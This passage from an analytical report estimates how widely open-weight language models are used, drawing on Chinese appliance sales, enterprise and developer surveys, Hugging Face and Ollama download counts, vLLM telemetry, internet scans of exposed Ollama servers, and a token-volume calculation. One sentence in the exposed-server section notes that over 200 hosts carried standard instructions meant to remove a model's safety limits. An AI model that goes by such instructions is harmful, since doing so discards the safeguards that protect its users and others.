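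Spending is a poor measure of how much these private systems are used, because an agency pays its supplier about the same whether staff use the server all day or hardly ever. IDC's figure also includes closed models that developers install on customers' premises, and it presumably misses organisations whose own engineers run free weights on machines they already have. It therefore doesn't show how many Chinese organisations self-host open models.

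Many state bodies and firms have bought an appliance, a server that arrives with a model and its software already installed. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese hardware companies rushed to sell DeepSeek appliances, and local governments, hospitals and banks announced that they had installed its models. These announcements are weak evidence of use, because officials had an incentive to be seen adopting a national success. IDC's analyst reports that some of the largest buyers of private systems have since bought more than once, which is stronger evidence of use.

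A "DeepSeek appliance" does not necessarily run R1. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so it needs about 336 GB of memory even at 4 bits per parameter, far more than a cheap server with one or two GPUs has. Sellers could install much smaller models on such servers, using ones that DeepSeek had made by training versions of Qwen and Llama on R1's answers. A count of "DeepSeek appliances" would therefore include some that run a modified Alibaba or Meta model, which is likely to be much worse than R1 at long agent tasks.

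An appliance keeps the model version it came with until somebody replaces that version. The supplier would know who bought the machine and may have sold a maintenance contract that includes newer models. In China the owner is often the government, which could order its agencies to upgrade without a host's help.

Cloud companies are now trying to win these customers over. IDC's analyst recommends that they offer finance, healthcare and government a dedicated cloud service in which data never leaves the customer's control. If that succeeds, some work that would have gone to private servers will run on machines that a cloud company operates, and that company will probably decide when to change the model.

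## What company and developer surveys report

Surveys can capture use that sales figures and gateway logs miss, such as when a company's own engineers run free weights on a server it already has. Published survey figures for open models range from 4% to 79%, mainly because the surveys measure different things. Some count every developer or organisation that uses an open model at all, while others estimate the share of work that open models do.

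McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, a 2025 report produced with the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, counted organisations that used any open model. SlashData, a firm that surveys software developers, counted developers instead in its May 2026 survey with Mozilla. Four reports from the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures estimate open models' share of companies' AI use: *2024* (2024), a mid-year update (2025), the annual report *2025* by Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), and *2026* (2026). Most of these surveys use the term "open source", but the models they name, such as Llama and DeepSeek, are open-weight.

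| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, autumn 2024 | 600 IT decision-makers at US firms with 50 or more employees | Share of use | 19% |
| McKinsey, 2025 | Over 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries | Organisations using any open model | 63% |
| Menlo Ventures, July 2025 | 150 technical decision-makers at startups and firms with 5,000 or more employees | Share of production workloads | 13% |
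| Tully and colleagues, November 2025 | 495 US decision-makers at companies using AI | Share of production workloads, as a guide to spending | 11% |
| SlashData, May 2026 | 1,494 developers adding AI to their applications | Developers using any open model | 79% |
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | About 400 US decision-makers | Share of tokens; share of spending | 19%; 4% |

### Ten firms and four correct answers

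Figures this far apart can all be right. Consider a hypothetical group of ten firms that together use 1,000 billion tokens a month. Two of them run coding agents around the clock, use 400 billion tokens each and buy only closed models. The other eight use 25 billion tokens each, half of them on open models. Eight of the ten firms use an open model, but open models process only 100 billion tokens, or 10% of the total.

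Open models' share is even lower when measured by spending. Menlo's average prices for 2026 were $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. At those prices, the ten firms spend $13,000 a month on open models, about 2% of the total, and $630,000 on closed ones.

| Question about the ten firms | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many firms use an open model? | 80% |
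| What share of its tokens does the average firm send to open models? | 40% |
| What share of all tokens do open models process? | 10% |
| What share of spending goes to open models? | 2% |

McKinsey's 63% and SlashData's 79% are comparable to the 80%, while Menlo's latest figures are comparable to the 10% and the 2%. In its 2025 surveys, Menlo asked respondents what share of their workloads used each model. A plain average of such answers would give 40% for the ten firms, so Menlo weighted each answer by the scale of the company's applications. If those weights are wrong, the result could be very inaccurate.

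AI spending seems to be uneven across companies. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the average company in Menlo's latest survey spent about 2.5 times what it had planned to spend on AI, while the median company spent 1.2 times its plan, so a few companies must have gone far over theirs.

This unevenness also affects trends. If one of the two big firms moved its agents to an open model, open models' share of tokens would rise from 10% to 50% and their share of spending from 2% to 16%. The number of firms using an open model would rise only from eight to nine, so the results of a survey that counts firms would hardly change.

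### Menlo's estimates since 2024

Menlo Ventures put open models' share at 20% for 2023 and 19% for 2024. The share fell to 13% in July 2025 and 11% that November, then returned to 19% in September 2026. In July 2025, Menlo attributed the fall to three causes: open models were nine to twelve months behind closed ones in performance, they were difficult to deploy, and companies were reluctant to use Chinese developers' services. Tully and colleagues added that Meta had released no major Llama model since April.

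The recovery came with lower prices. The average price of open-model tokens fell by a factor of 3.3 in the year to September 2026, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). Companies used 22.5 times as many open-model tokens as a year earlier and 12.1 times as many closed-model ones. Open models' share of spending still fell, from 6% to 4%.

Menlo's series is not fully consistent. The July 2025 report says its shares measure production use, not spending. A few months later, Tully and colleagues used the same kind of survey answer but said their shares approximated spending. The 2026 report gives the old 11% as a share of usage and puts the share of spending at 6%. Menlo also changed whom it surveyed, from firms with at least 50 employees in 2024 to startups and very large companies in mid-2025. This change could easily explain the drop from 13% to 11%. The rise from 11% to 19% is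 large enough to be more convincing, and the gateways also recorded an increase over the same period.

Menlo's total for open models is about 2,900 trillion tokens a month, or 97 trillion a day, more than five times OpenRouter's entire traffic in mid-September. If that is right, companies send most of their open-model requests somewhere other than OpenRouter. Menlo surveyed about 400 people, who control AI budgets of a little over $4 billion. That is about 2% of the $177 billion that Menlo estimates companies are spending, so Menlo must have scaled up their answers or combined them with other data.

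The breakdown by developer needs even more caution. In late 2025, Tully and colleagues found that Chinese models accounted for about 10% of companies' open-model use. By September 2026, Chinese models had 89% of open-model spending, with 61% going to Moonshot's Kimi, 15% to DeepSeek, 11% to GLM and 3% to Qwen. Llama had 7%. Part of the increase comes from measuring spending instead of use, since Kimi costs far more per token than DeepSeek, but the gateway records make a real shift towards Chinese models hard to doubt. The smaller shares are less reliable. Qwen's 3%, for example, is about 0.1% of all spending on models, which is too little for a survey of this size to measure.

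### Investors' surveys and their portfolios

Menlo discloses in its reports that it is an investor in Anthropic, and its estimates are favourable to the company. They put Anthropic's share of spending on model APIs at 40% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, compared with 27% and 31% for OpenAI. Menlo also owns part of OpenRouter, which benefits when customers take an interest in open models, so Menlo's interests are mixed.

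*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a survey by another investor, a16z, puts OpenAI first instead. It covers 100 companies from the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. OpenAI, in which a16z has invested, had about 56% of these companies' spending on models, according to The Decoder. An Enterprise Technology Research survey of about 500 respondents also had OpenAI ahead in March 2026, with 56% of companies using it and planning to continue, against 48% for Claude, as SaaStr reported. That survey counts each company equally, so one with a few ChatGPT licences counts as much as one that runs thousands of Claude agents.

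The two investors' survey results could differ even if neither is biased, since a16z surveyed only very large companies. The results also agree more closely on open models than on which vendor leads among closed ones. In the a16z survey, more than a third of companies preferred closed models, and the preference was growing. These companies cited faster improvement, a shortage of in-house AI staff and data security.

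Stated preferences have been a poor guide to what companies do, however. In an earlier survey, a16z found that 46% of respondents preferred or strongly preferred open models going into 2024. At the time, it estimated that closed models held 80% to 90% of the 2023 market. By Menlo's estimates, open models' share fell by almost half over the next two years.

### What developers told SlashData and Mozilla

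In SlashData's survey, 79% of developers adding AI to their applications used open models and 71% used closed ones. Adoption of open models was highest in Greater China and the rest of East Asia, at 89% each, compared with 70% in Western Europe, according to Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*.

Among developers who used open models, 51% had one in production, meaning in a live product. The equivalent figure for closed models was 63%. Mozilla's announcement puts the 51% next to the 79% of respondents who used open models, so both could be misread as shares of all developers. About 40% of all respondents had an open model in production (79% times 51%), compared with 45% for closed models, so the gap across all respondents is about 5 points, not 12.

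Mozilla announced the survey as covering over 950 developers, while SlashData and Carey give a sample of 1,494. The numbers differ because the comparison of companies by size in SlashData's article uses only the 954 professional developers in the sample. The 79% figure is based on all 1,494.

Those 1,494 people belong to a minority of developers. In December 2024, only 21% of developers added AI to their applications, according to SlashData's *New tech industry data* (2024). At that rate, 79% of this group would be about one in six of all developers. The share who add AI has probably risen since, but it still excludes developers who only use a coding assistant. A separate SlashData survey from early 2026 also found open models ahead among developers who add AI to applications, though closed models were becoming more common.

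Mozilla gives the obstacles that developers named:

| Obstacle to using open models | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Model performance not good enough | 17% |
| No major challenges | 12% |

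In South Asia, 39% of respondents worried about security, compared with 18% in Greater China. In South America, 30% complained of complex deployment, compared with 11% in East Asia outside Greater China.

Mozilla and SlashData conclude that open models reach production less often than closed ones because the tools around them are poor, not the models themselves. Their main evidence is that production rates for closed models rise from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large ones, while those for open models rise only from 53% to 57%. They argue that if money or expertise were the obstacle, large companies would have overcome it.

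That argument is incomplete. Large companies may favour closed models because the sellers supply the security certificates that their lawyers ask for, and Mozilla itself lists such certificates among closed vendors' advantages. The two most common complaints, cost and security, are only partly about tools. Developers who judged open models too weak at the outset may also never have adopted one, and so would be missing from the production rates. One of Menlo's 2025 respondents started with Llama and DeepSeek but went back to closed models because the open ones fell behind. Mozilla also campaigns for open-source AI, so a need for better tools is a more welcome finding for it than a need for better models. Still, only 17% complained about performance, and developers who had given up on open models mostly blamed integration and upkeep.

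### Do respondents know which models they run?

All of these results depend on respondents knowing which of their models are open. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) tested this in September, with 102 respondents from organisations of 100 or more employees and from consultancies that serve them. Of those who answered the question, 27% did not know which of their models were open-weight or could not say with confidence. Because the sample is small, the margin of error is at least nine percentage points either way, but a share nine points lower would still be nearly one organisation in five.

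Most of the organisations running open-weight models also couldn't say whether any of those models came from a Chinese laboratory. This makes Menlo's detailed split between Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen harder to trust, unless its respondents were much better informed or Menlo could check their answers against other records.

Surveys probably miss some open-model use, because few executives would list the models that Wiz found bundled inside other firms' software. Surveys may also overcount if managers report a trial of Llama that ended a year ago.

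If a government wanted companies to report the open-weight models they run, more than a quarter of the companies might have to take an inventory first, judging by VentureBeat's result.

### How much of the time GPUs sit idle

Among VentureBeat's respondents with AI in production, 81% said the GPUs they use are idle at least half the time, compared with 80% in August. Since an idle GPU costs as much as a busy one, these answers imply that most of these companies pay at least twice as much per token as they would if their GPUs were always busy.

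The answers are estimates, and probably rough ones. Only 22% of the organisations said they rigorously track the return on their AI infrastructure, and a purchasing manager may not know how much the servers are used at night. The question also covers GPUs in general, which may be training models or running closed ones under licence. The survey is therefore better evidence that company GPUs are often idle than of what self-hosting an open model costs.

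A company with heavy, steady demand can do much better. Carey reports Mozilla's example of the payments company Stripe, which cut its inference costs by 73% after moving to open models on vLLM. Stripe now handles 50 million calls a day with a third of the GPUs it needed before. Since it already had a large fleet of GPUs, the saving may come as much from more efficient software as from using open models. Few companies have that many calls to keep their GPUs busy.

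### Where companies say their AI runs

SlashData's 79% and McKinsey's 63% include both people who call an open model through a host and people who install it themselves. The 23% who named deployment, hosting or scaling as an obstacle in SlashData's survey had presumably tried self-hosting or looked into it, because a developer who buys tokens from a host such as Fireworks has no servers to scale. This figure doesn't show what share of people self-host, because others may do so without difficulty.

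The surveys on where AI runs cover all kinds of AI. The research company Omdia surveyed companies in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region for Schneider Electric, which sells power and cooling equipment for data centres. Technical Review Middle East's *On-premises AI infrastructure surges amid sovereignty concerns* reports that 55% of them were choosing "company-owned, on-premises infrastructure for at least part of their AI deployments". The most common reason was data privacy and security, at 30%, followed by reliability at 22% and regulatory compliance at 21%.

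The 55% would include a factory that checks its products with a camera and a small vision model, even if its staff did all their other AI work on a closed cloud service. "Choosing" could also include companies that haven't installed anything yet. Only 23% of respondents already had AI models that delivered value, and more than half said that at most one in five of their trials reached production. The 55% is therefore not a useful minimum for how many companies self-host an open-weight model. Schneider Electric also has an obvious interest in a high number.

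VentureBeat's respondents seemed much less interested in owning machines. Of 62 organisations that planned to adopt a new computing platform within a year and named one, 8% (about five) were considering GPUs on their own premises or their own GPUs in a shared data centre, and 5% (about three) were considering a self-managed system built from open-source software. Google Cloud and Oracle's cloud were each being considered by 31%.

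The two surveys are compatible. Omdia's figure includes any on-premises AI, however little, while VentureBeat's covers only the next purchase and leaves out companies content with the servers they have. Together, they suggest that many companies keep some AI in their own buildings and that most plan to buy their next capacity from a cloud.

In Menlo's 2026 survey, only 10% of AI developers gave models further training on their own data, up from 6% a year earlier, and 91% of those relied on outside partners, according to 观察者网, which gives Cursor's work with Fireworks as an example. Most companies with a customised model therefore have at least one supplier that knows which model they started from. That supplier could be a regulable provider even if it doesn't run the finished model.

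### Why surveys and gateways disagree

According to Menlo, open models accounted for 19% of companies' tokens in September 2026. Vercel's figure for August was 56%, and the share on Databricks peaked at about 33% in September.

The gap between Menlo's and Databricks' figures may be smaller than it looks, because Databricks' index leaves out what the same companies buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. If customers sent another 74 tokens to closed models elsewhere for every 100 in the index, the 33 open-model tokens would be 19% of 174, which matches Menlo's figure. Nobody has published the real number, but 74 is plausible for companies that already have contracts with the big laboratories.

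Vercel's customers differ from the people Menlo surveys. Most of Vercel's traffic comes from consumer applications, whose builders can switch models easily. Menlo surveys people such as bank technology chiefs, who need their security department's approval before using a new supplier. Tully and colleagues found the same split in 2025, with Chinese open models spreading quickly among startups and independent developers but accounting for only about 1% of large companies' use.

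The gap widens further when one source measures tokens and another measures spending. *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国* (吕, 2026) reports that by 1 November 2026, Chinese models had processed more tokens than American ones on OpenRouter for 27 weeks in a row and held four of the top five places. In Menlo's survey, open models received 4% of spending, and Chinese open models received 89% of that, or 3.6% of the total. Depending on which figure they see, readers could conclude that Chinese models dominate or that American companies hardly use them.

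Where gateway logs and surveys overlap, the logs are more reliable on which model answered a request because they don't depend on anyone's memory. Surveys are the better source on large companies that buy directly from a developer or a cloud provider. Neither is much use for counting people who run a model at home, because Menlo, McKinsey and VentureBeat ask about organisations, and requests that stay on a laptop don't pass through a gateway.

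## Traces of local use: downloads, telemetry and scans of exposed servers

A model that runs on someone's own computer leaves traces elsewhere. The website that hosts the weights records the download, and the program that runs the model may send usage data to its developers. Some owners also leave a server open to the internet by mistake, and researchers who find it can list the models on it. These traces are good evidence that many people run models themselves, but they show almost nothing about how many tokens those people use.

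### The programs that run local models

The program llama.cpp runs language models on ordinary computers. Georgi Gerganov released it in March 2023, aiming to run a 4-bit model on a MacBook. In *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, Willison (2026) credits it with making local models possible on consumer hardware. Its developers joined Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model weights, in February 2026.

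LM Studio is a desktop app built on llama.cpp that lets people find, download and run models without typing commands, according to EarlyTerms' *LM Studio*. It can also serve a model to a coding agent on the same machine. Ollama does much the same with a single typed command. Most of its users are probably individuals, but some may be renting the computer it runs on. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) points out that Ollama also runs on cloud machines, and that AWS and DigitalOcean offer one-click installations.

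vLLM mainly serves data centres, where one server answers many people at once. Meta and Google use it in production, according to a16z, which has invested in Inferact, a startup led by vLLM's maintainers.

The latest counts measure something different for each program. The figure for llama.cpp comes from *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), a scan of servers reachable from the internet. The figure for LM Studio is an estimate by Indexator, a directory of AI tools. Ollama's figures come from The Next Web's article *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers*. vLLM's come from Luu's *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (2026) and from *Project Update*, a set of slides by Smith, one of vLLM's core maintainers.

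| Program | Mostly serves | Latest count | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | Individuals, often inside another program | 4,234 servers reachable from the internet | April 2025 |
| LM Studio | Individuals | 3.2 million website visits a month | April 2026 |
| Ollama | Individuals and small servers | 8.9 million developers a month; nearly 1 million installs a week | July 2026 |
| vLLM | Data centres | Over 500,000 GPUs running around the clock | Spring 2026 |
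| vLLM | Data centres | 5.6 million installs and 2.5 million downloads of ready-to-run packages a month | July 2026 |

Ollama's installs can't all be new users. Monthly users doubled between January and July, a gain of about 4.5 million, which would have taken only five weeks at a million a week. Tunguz, whose firm led Ollama's latest funding round, writes that the number of users is growing by nearly a million every week, but that figure more likely counts installs, many of them on second machines, on test servers or by people who soon stop using Ollama.

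The 8.9 million also includes people who use Ollama's cloud models. The Next Web reports that Ollama is present in 85% of Fortune 500 companies. A company could count toward that figure if just one employee has Ollama on a laptop.

Website visits are an even less reliable measure of how many people use LM Studio, since one person may visit several times and another may install the app once and never return to the site. LM Studio's developer probably couldn't measure use much better. According to Wyse, a software directory, the company receives data only when people search for or download models, when the app checks for updates, or when someone emails support.

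vLLM has the most informative telemetry, meaning data that a program automatically sends to its developers. The example record in vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* comes from a machine on Google's cloud with two Nvidia L4 GPUs. It gives the version of vLLM and the general design of the model, but not the model's name or how many tokens it processed. A company's customised Qwen model and the original would probably look the same. Users can turn the reporting off, so the developers' count of GPUs is likely to be too low. It also counts a GPU that sits idle half the day the same as one that is always busy.

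### Why Ollama's pulls outnumber its users

Ollama keeps a library of models separate from Hugging Face and shows how many times people or programs have pulled (downloaded) each one. The table, taken from Ollama's library page, lists the eight most-pulled entries around May 2026 and two newer ones.

| Entry in Ollama's library | Pulls (millions) | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Marked as supporting tool calls |
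|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 114.1 | 8 to 405 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.0 | 1.5 to 671 | Yes |
| nomic-embed-text | 68.9 | Not stated | No |
| Llama 3.2 | 68.5 | 1 and 3 | Yes |
| Gemma 3 | 36.5 | 0.27 to 27 | No |
| Qwen2.5 | 29.5 | 0.5 to 72 | Yes |
| Mistral | 29.1 | 7 | Yes |
| Qwen3 | 28.5 | 0.6 to 235 | Yes |
| gpt-oss | 9.5 | 20 and 120 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5 | 9.3 | 0.8 to 122 | Yes |

Llama 3.1 alone has nearly 13 pulls for every person who used Ollama in July. Some of those pulls came from people who have since stopped using Ollama, but automated systems and repeated downloads must account for many of the rest. The third entry, nomic-embed-text, turns documents into lists of numbers so that software can search them, and doesn't generate text.

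These are lifetime totals, so they favour older models. Llama 3.1 averaged 5.2 million pulls a month over the about 22 months since its release, and Qwen3.5 averaged 3.1 million over about three months. These averages don't show which model people pulled more in May.

The totals also combine all sizes of a model. A laptop can run the smallest DeepSeek-R1, which is a modified Qwen model, but not the largest. Pulling a model that supports tool calls isn't evidence of agent use either, since many people who pull Llama 3.1 only chat with it.

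### What Hugging Face counts as a download

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about 75% of those downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

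Because a large model comes as dozens of files, Hugging Face counts only requests for certain marker files, usually a small settings file called config.json, according to its *Models Download Stats*. Someone who downloads a model in 100 pieces therefore normally adds one download.

The exception is GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses. A GGUF file contains a complete model, and publishers often offer the same model at ten or twenty levels of quantization. Hugging Face counts every GGUF file, so a person who copies the whole collection adds ten or twenty downloads. It would also count a very large model several times if the publisher had split it into several GGUF files.

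Hugging Face's download count also includes HEAD requests, in which a program requests information about a file without fetching it. A server that already has a model can send one each time it starts, to check whether the publisher has changed anything. Restarting the server can therefore add a download even though it keeps using its existing copy.

Hugging Face says its public download figures are not deduplicated by user, so they can count the same person more than once. The rule for datasets is stricter, as files that go to the same internet address within five minutes count as one download, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*. Publishers on Hugging Face's Enterprise Plus plan can pay extra for data on how many different downloaders their models have. Alibaba could therefore learn much more than the public about who downloads Qwen, but not how long they keep using it.

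Hugging Face's download counts understate some use. A cloud company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers from that copy. People can also get models from other sites, such as ModelScope in China or Ollama's library, which don't add to Hugging Face's count. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these gaps and warn that automated tests and bots inflate the totals, especially for small models. The 75% share for small models is therefore weak evidence of what people use.

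In a question on Hugging Face's forum, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user reported that the all-time download counts of several models had fallen from one day to the next. A running total can't fall, so Hugging Face may sometimes revise its figures. Such revisions would affect any estimate of new downloads made by subtracting an earlier total from a later one, as Lambert and Brand do for each month since August 2025.

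Lambert and Brand argue that the broad trends survive these problems because other measures of use correlate strongly with downloads. This seems right for the rise of Chinese models, but less so for individual developers. Llama's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, counting only each month's ten most-used open models, but Llama still accounted for about a tenth of the new modified models published on Hugging Face.

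### One company and one hobbyist

Suppose a company uses a small open model to sort 2,000 customer emails a day, at 500 tokens each. It runs the model on ten temporary servers. Each server starts from scratch three times a day and requests the model from Hugging Face every time, which makes 10,950 downloads a year. The company's engineers also run an automated test 20 times a day, 250 working days a year. Each run requests the model again, which adds 5,000 downloads.

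A hobbyist downloads one GGUF file of the same model and uses it to generate text for an hour every day for a year, at 25 tokens a second.

| User | Downloads in a year | Tokens in a year | Tokens per download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, requesting the model at every start | 15,950 | 365 million | 23,000 |
| Same company, with one shared copy | 1 | 365 million | 365 million |
| Hobbyist | 1 | 33 million | 33 million |

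The company accounts for as many downloads as 15,950 hobbyists, although it processes only about eleven times as many tokens as one hobbyist. If an engineer saves a copy of the model on the company's own storage, nearly all of these downloads stop, but the company uses the model just as much. Hugging Face counts each internet address once every five minutes for datasets. Doing the same for models would combine downloads by servers that start together, but not those from restarts spread through the day.

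vLLM's developers use this kind of shared storage. They test their software hundreds of times a day, and each run has hundreds of jobs. If there were 200 runs with 200 jobs each, and every job fetched a model from Hugging Face, the tests would add 40,000 downloads a day. Luu explains that they instead download the models once for each group of machines, and that the jobs read them from there. Projects that haven't set this up can have a large effect on the count for a small model that is convenient for testing.

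### Scans of Ollama servers left open

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. If someone changes one setting to allow requests from elsewhere, and the machine has a public internet address, anyone who finds it can use the model without a password. The server's replies also list the models it holds and what they can do. *Ollama Drama* (2025) describes a search for such servers by Censys, a company that scans the internet.

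SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys on a longer study, *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026. Over 293 days of scanning, the researchers recorded 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. China had a little over 30% of them, followed by the United States, Germany and France, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Far fewer than the 175,108 hosts were online at any one time. The researchers made 7.23 million observations, or about 24,700 a day. They saw 36% of the hosts only once, while about 23,000 persistent hosts produced roughly three-quarters of the observations, an average of about 240 each. This suggests that the scanner recorded each reachable server about once a day, which would mean roughly 25,000 were open on a typical day. The total probably counts some machines more than once, because home internet providers often change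 their customers' addresses.

Other counts vary even more. The blog post *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* compares two searches with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. An article on longform.social combines data from Shodan and Censys. NewMaxx (2026) reports an estimate by the security company Cyera. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) gives a newer Censys count that covers many programs besides Ollama.

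| Date | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 293 days of 2025 | 175,108 | All Ollama hosts that SentinelLABS and Censys saw |
| September 2025 | 1,139 | Ollama servers in a Shodan search by Cisco Talos |
| April 2026 | Over 25,000 | The same Shodan search, repeated |
| 11 May 2026 | 25,000 to 30,000 | Ollama servers in Shodan's and Censys's data |
| May 2026 | About 300,000 | Cyera's estimate for Ollama |
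| July 2026 | Over 294,000 | Addresses exposing any of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025 |

The blogger who repeated the Shodan search thinks better indexing explains only some of the 22-fold rise. But if about 25,000 servers were already open on a typical day in 2025, indexing could explain nearly all of it. Cyera's estimate is hard to reconcile with the others because its figure for Ollama alone is higher than Censys's later total for 43 tools. It may include every server seen over a long period. The single-day counts agree best, at about 25,000 to 30,000 servers.

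### What the open servers were running

About half or only a third of the servers may have been in homes, depending on how their networks are grouped. SentinelLABS found 56% of hosts on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband. Under a different grouping, 32% were on telecom and residential networks and another 32% were on the largest clouds. A government could therefore reach roughly a third of these servers through the big cloud companies. The researchers couldn't determine the network type for 16% to 19% of hosts.

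The models were mostly small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, on 26% of hosts, with smaller models close behind. Formats of about 4 bits per parameter made up 72% of the total. These sizes and formats fit the memory limits of ordinary computers. The most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, although successors to Qwen2 and Gemma 2 were available for most of the scan. DeepSeek-R1 ranks second in Ollama's pulls but isn't among the top three families, probably because the scan grouped its smaller versions with the Qwen and Llama models they are built on.

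Just over 48% of hosts advertised support for tool calls. Ollama reports what the installed model supports, so any server with Llama 3.1 would qualify, even without an agent program to carry out the calls. The figure therefore shows how many servers could supply the model for an agent, whether or not they did. SentinelLABS goes too far in treating it as a sign that the servers can run code and reach other systems.

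A smaller group of about 5,000 hosts looks more like working infrastructure. These hosts had all of these abilities and averaged 87% uptime, with 1.8 models loaded. Home machines tended to hold more models but run them less often. At least 201 hosts had standard instructions meant to remove a model's safety limits.

SentinelLABS and Censys counted misconfigured servers, which may not resemble other local installations. The 25,000 to 30,000 servers open on one day equal about 0.3% of Ollama's monthly users. Cloud machines are probably overrepresented because they often have public addresses, while a laptop behind a home router is usually unreachable from outside even if its owner changes the setting. Companies with competent security staff and people who only use a model on the computer in front of them are probably underrepresented.

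The owner of an exposed server may not have chosen the models that a scan finds on it. *Ollama in the Wild* notes that an open server lets outsiders download, copy and delete models as well as use them, so a stranger who used the server to run a different model would change what the next scan finds.

### Mozilla.ai's objection to OpenRouter's data

Aubakirova and colleagues reported that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share on OpenRouter. Mozilla.ai's objection that OpenRouter's data miss local use applies especially to these models, because people can run them on their own computers. Its article *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* called it "highly probable" that people widely use small models for private tasks such as translation and summarising.

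Mozilla.ai is right that a falling share on the gateway doesn't prove that people use small models less. The share could also have fallen because use of large models grew faster. But its article gives no figure for local use, and it ends by promoting the company's own product for tracking such use. The objection shows that local use is unmeasured, so it could be large or small.

Ollama's 8.9 million monthly users make it likely that many people run small models. Whether they process many tokens is a separate question, and a rough calculation helps to answer it:

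tokens a day = people × share of work done locally × seconds of writing × output tokens per second × (1 + input tokens per output token)

Only the first of these inputs is based on a published figure. The middle case adds a guess of about 3 million people who use other programs but not Ollama. The 70% local share comes from Tunguz, who runs 70% to 80% of his own work locally and most likely isn't typical.

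The writing speed depends on how fast a machine can read the model's weights. A laptop whose memory delivers 100 GB a second can read the 4 GB of weights in an 8-billion-parameter model at most 25 times a second. The ratio of input to output tokens is a compromise between a short chat, which has a few input tokens for each output token, and the hypothetical bug fix from earlier sections, which has about 70. The input count includes text in full each time a program resends it, as gateways' counts do.

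The last column of the table shows how the result changes when one assumption moves from its low value to its high value and the others stay at their middle values.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Trillions of tokens a day if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People using local-model programs each month | 8.9 million | 12 million | 20 million | 1.0 to 2.3 |
| Share of their work done on their own machines | 50% | 70% | 90% | 1.0 to 1.8 |
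| Minutes of writing per person per day | 1 | 10 | 60 | 0.1 to 8.3 |
| Output tokens per second | 10 | 25 | 50 | 0.6 to 2.8 |
| Input tokens per output token | 3 | 10 | 30 | 0.5 to 3.9 |

The middle case comes to about 1.4 trillion tokens a day. The total is 0.01 trillion if every assumption is low and 100 trillion if every assumption is high. Those extremes are unlikely, because all five guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. Per person per day, the low case amounts to a few short answers, the middle case to about as much writing as one bug fix, and the high case to nearly twelve bug fixes.

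The estimate depends most on how long each user's model spends generating text. The middle case assumes ten minutes a day, which gives about a sixth of OpenRouter's traffic in June. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) puts that traffic at about 250 trillion tokens a month. At an hour a day, local use would roughly equal it. Matching the 40 trillion tokens a day that Fireworks reported in July would take nearly five hours a day.

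Agents make long running times more plausible, since a person can leave one working overnight. Ollama's chief executive, Jeff Morgan, said that open models became good enough around January for agent work such as coding. If a tenth of users ran agents for five hours a day and everyone else's models generated nothing, the average would be 30 minutes per user and the total about 4.2 trillion tokens. A survey of how long people's local models run each day would therefore improve the estimate more than a better count of users.

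On present evidence, Mozilla.ai is probably right that many people use small models locally, but the tokens they generate are likely to be a modest addition to hosted use. The estimate excludes AI features built into phones and companies that run open models on data-centre GPUs.

Companies' GPUs could easily generate more tokens than personal machines. In the middle case, all personal machines together generate about 126 billion tokens a day. Smith reports a benchmark in which vLLM generated 10,100 tokens a second on each GPU that was producing output. At that speed, about 145 GPUs could match all those machines, although others would be needed to process the prompts. vLLM runs on more than 500,000 GPUs, and if they averaged 1% of the benchmark speed, they would generate about 35 times as many tokens as the personal machines.

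Those GPUs belong to hosts, clouds and companies running models for their own staff. vLLM's telemetry can record which cloud a machine is on, so its developers may be able to estimate how many of the GPUs in the telemetry data are at each big cloud company. The telemetry doesn't record whether the cloud's customer is a host like Fireworks or a bank running its own agent.

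## Small agent models on phones and laptops

People mostly run small models on their own machines. Agent work demands more of a model than chat does, because a tool call with the wrong date schedules a dinner for the wrong day, while a clumsy chat reply is still readable. In late 2026, small open-weight models handle single tool calls fairly well but fail nearly all of the hardest multi-step tests.

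### Which small models can call tools

The table lists small models whose developers trained them to call tools. The memory column covers only the weights, not the working memory for context.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Weights at 4 bits (GB) | Context (tokens) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | Liquid AI | 2.6 | 1.3 | 128,000 | Liquid AI's own |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 3.8 | 1.9 | 128,000 | MIT |
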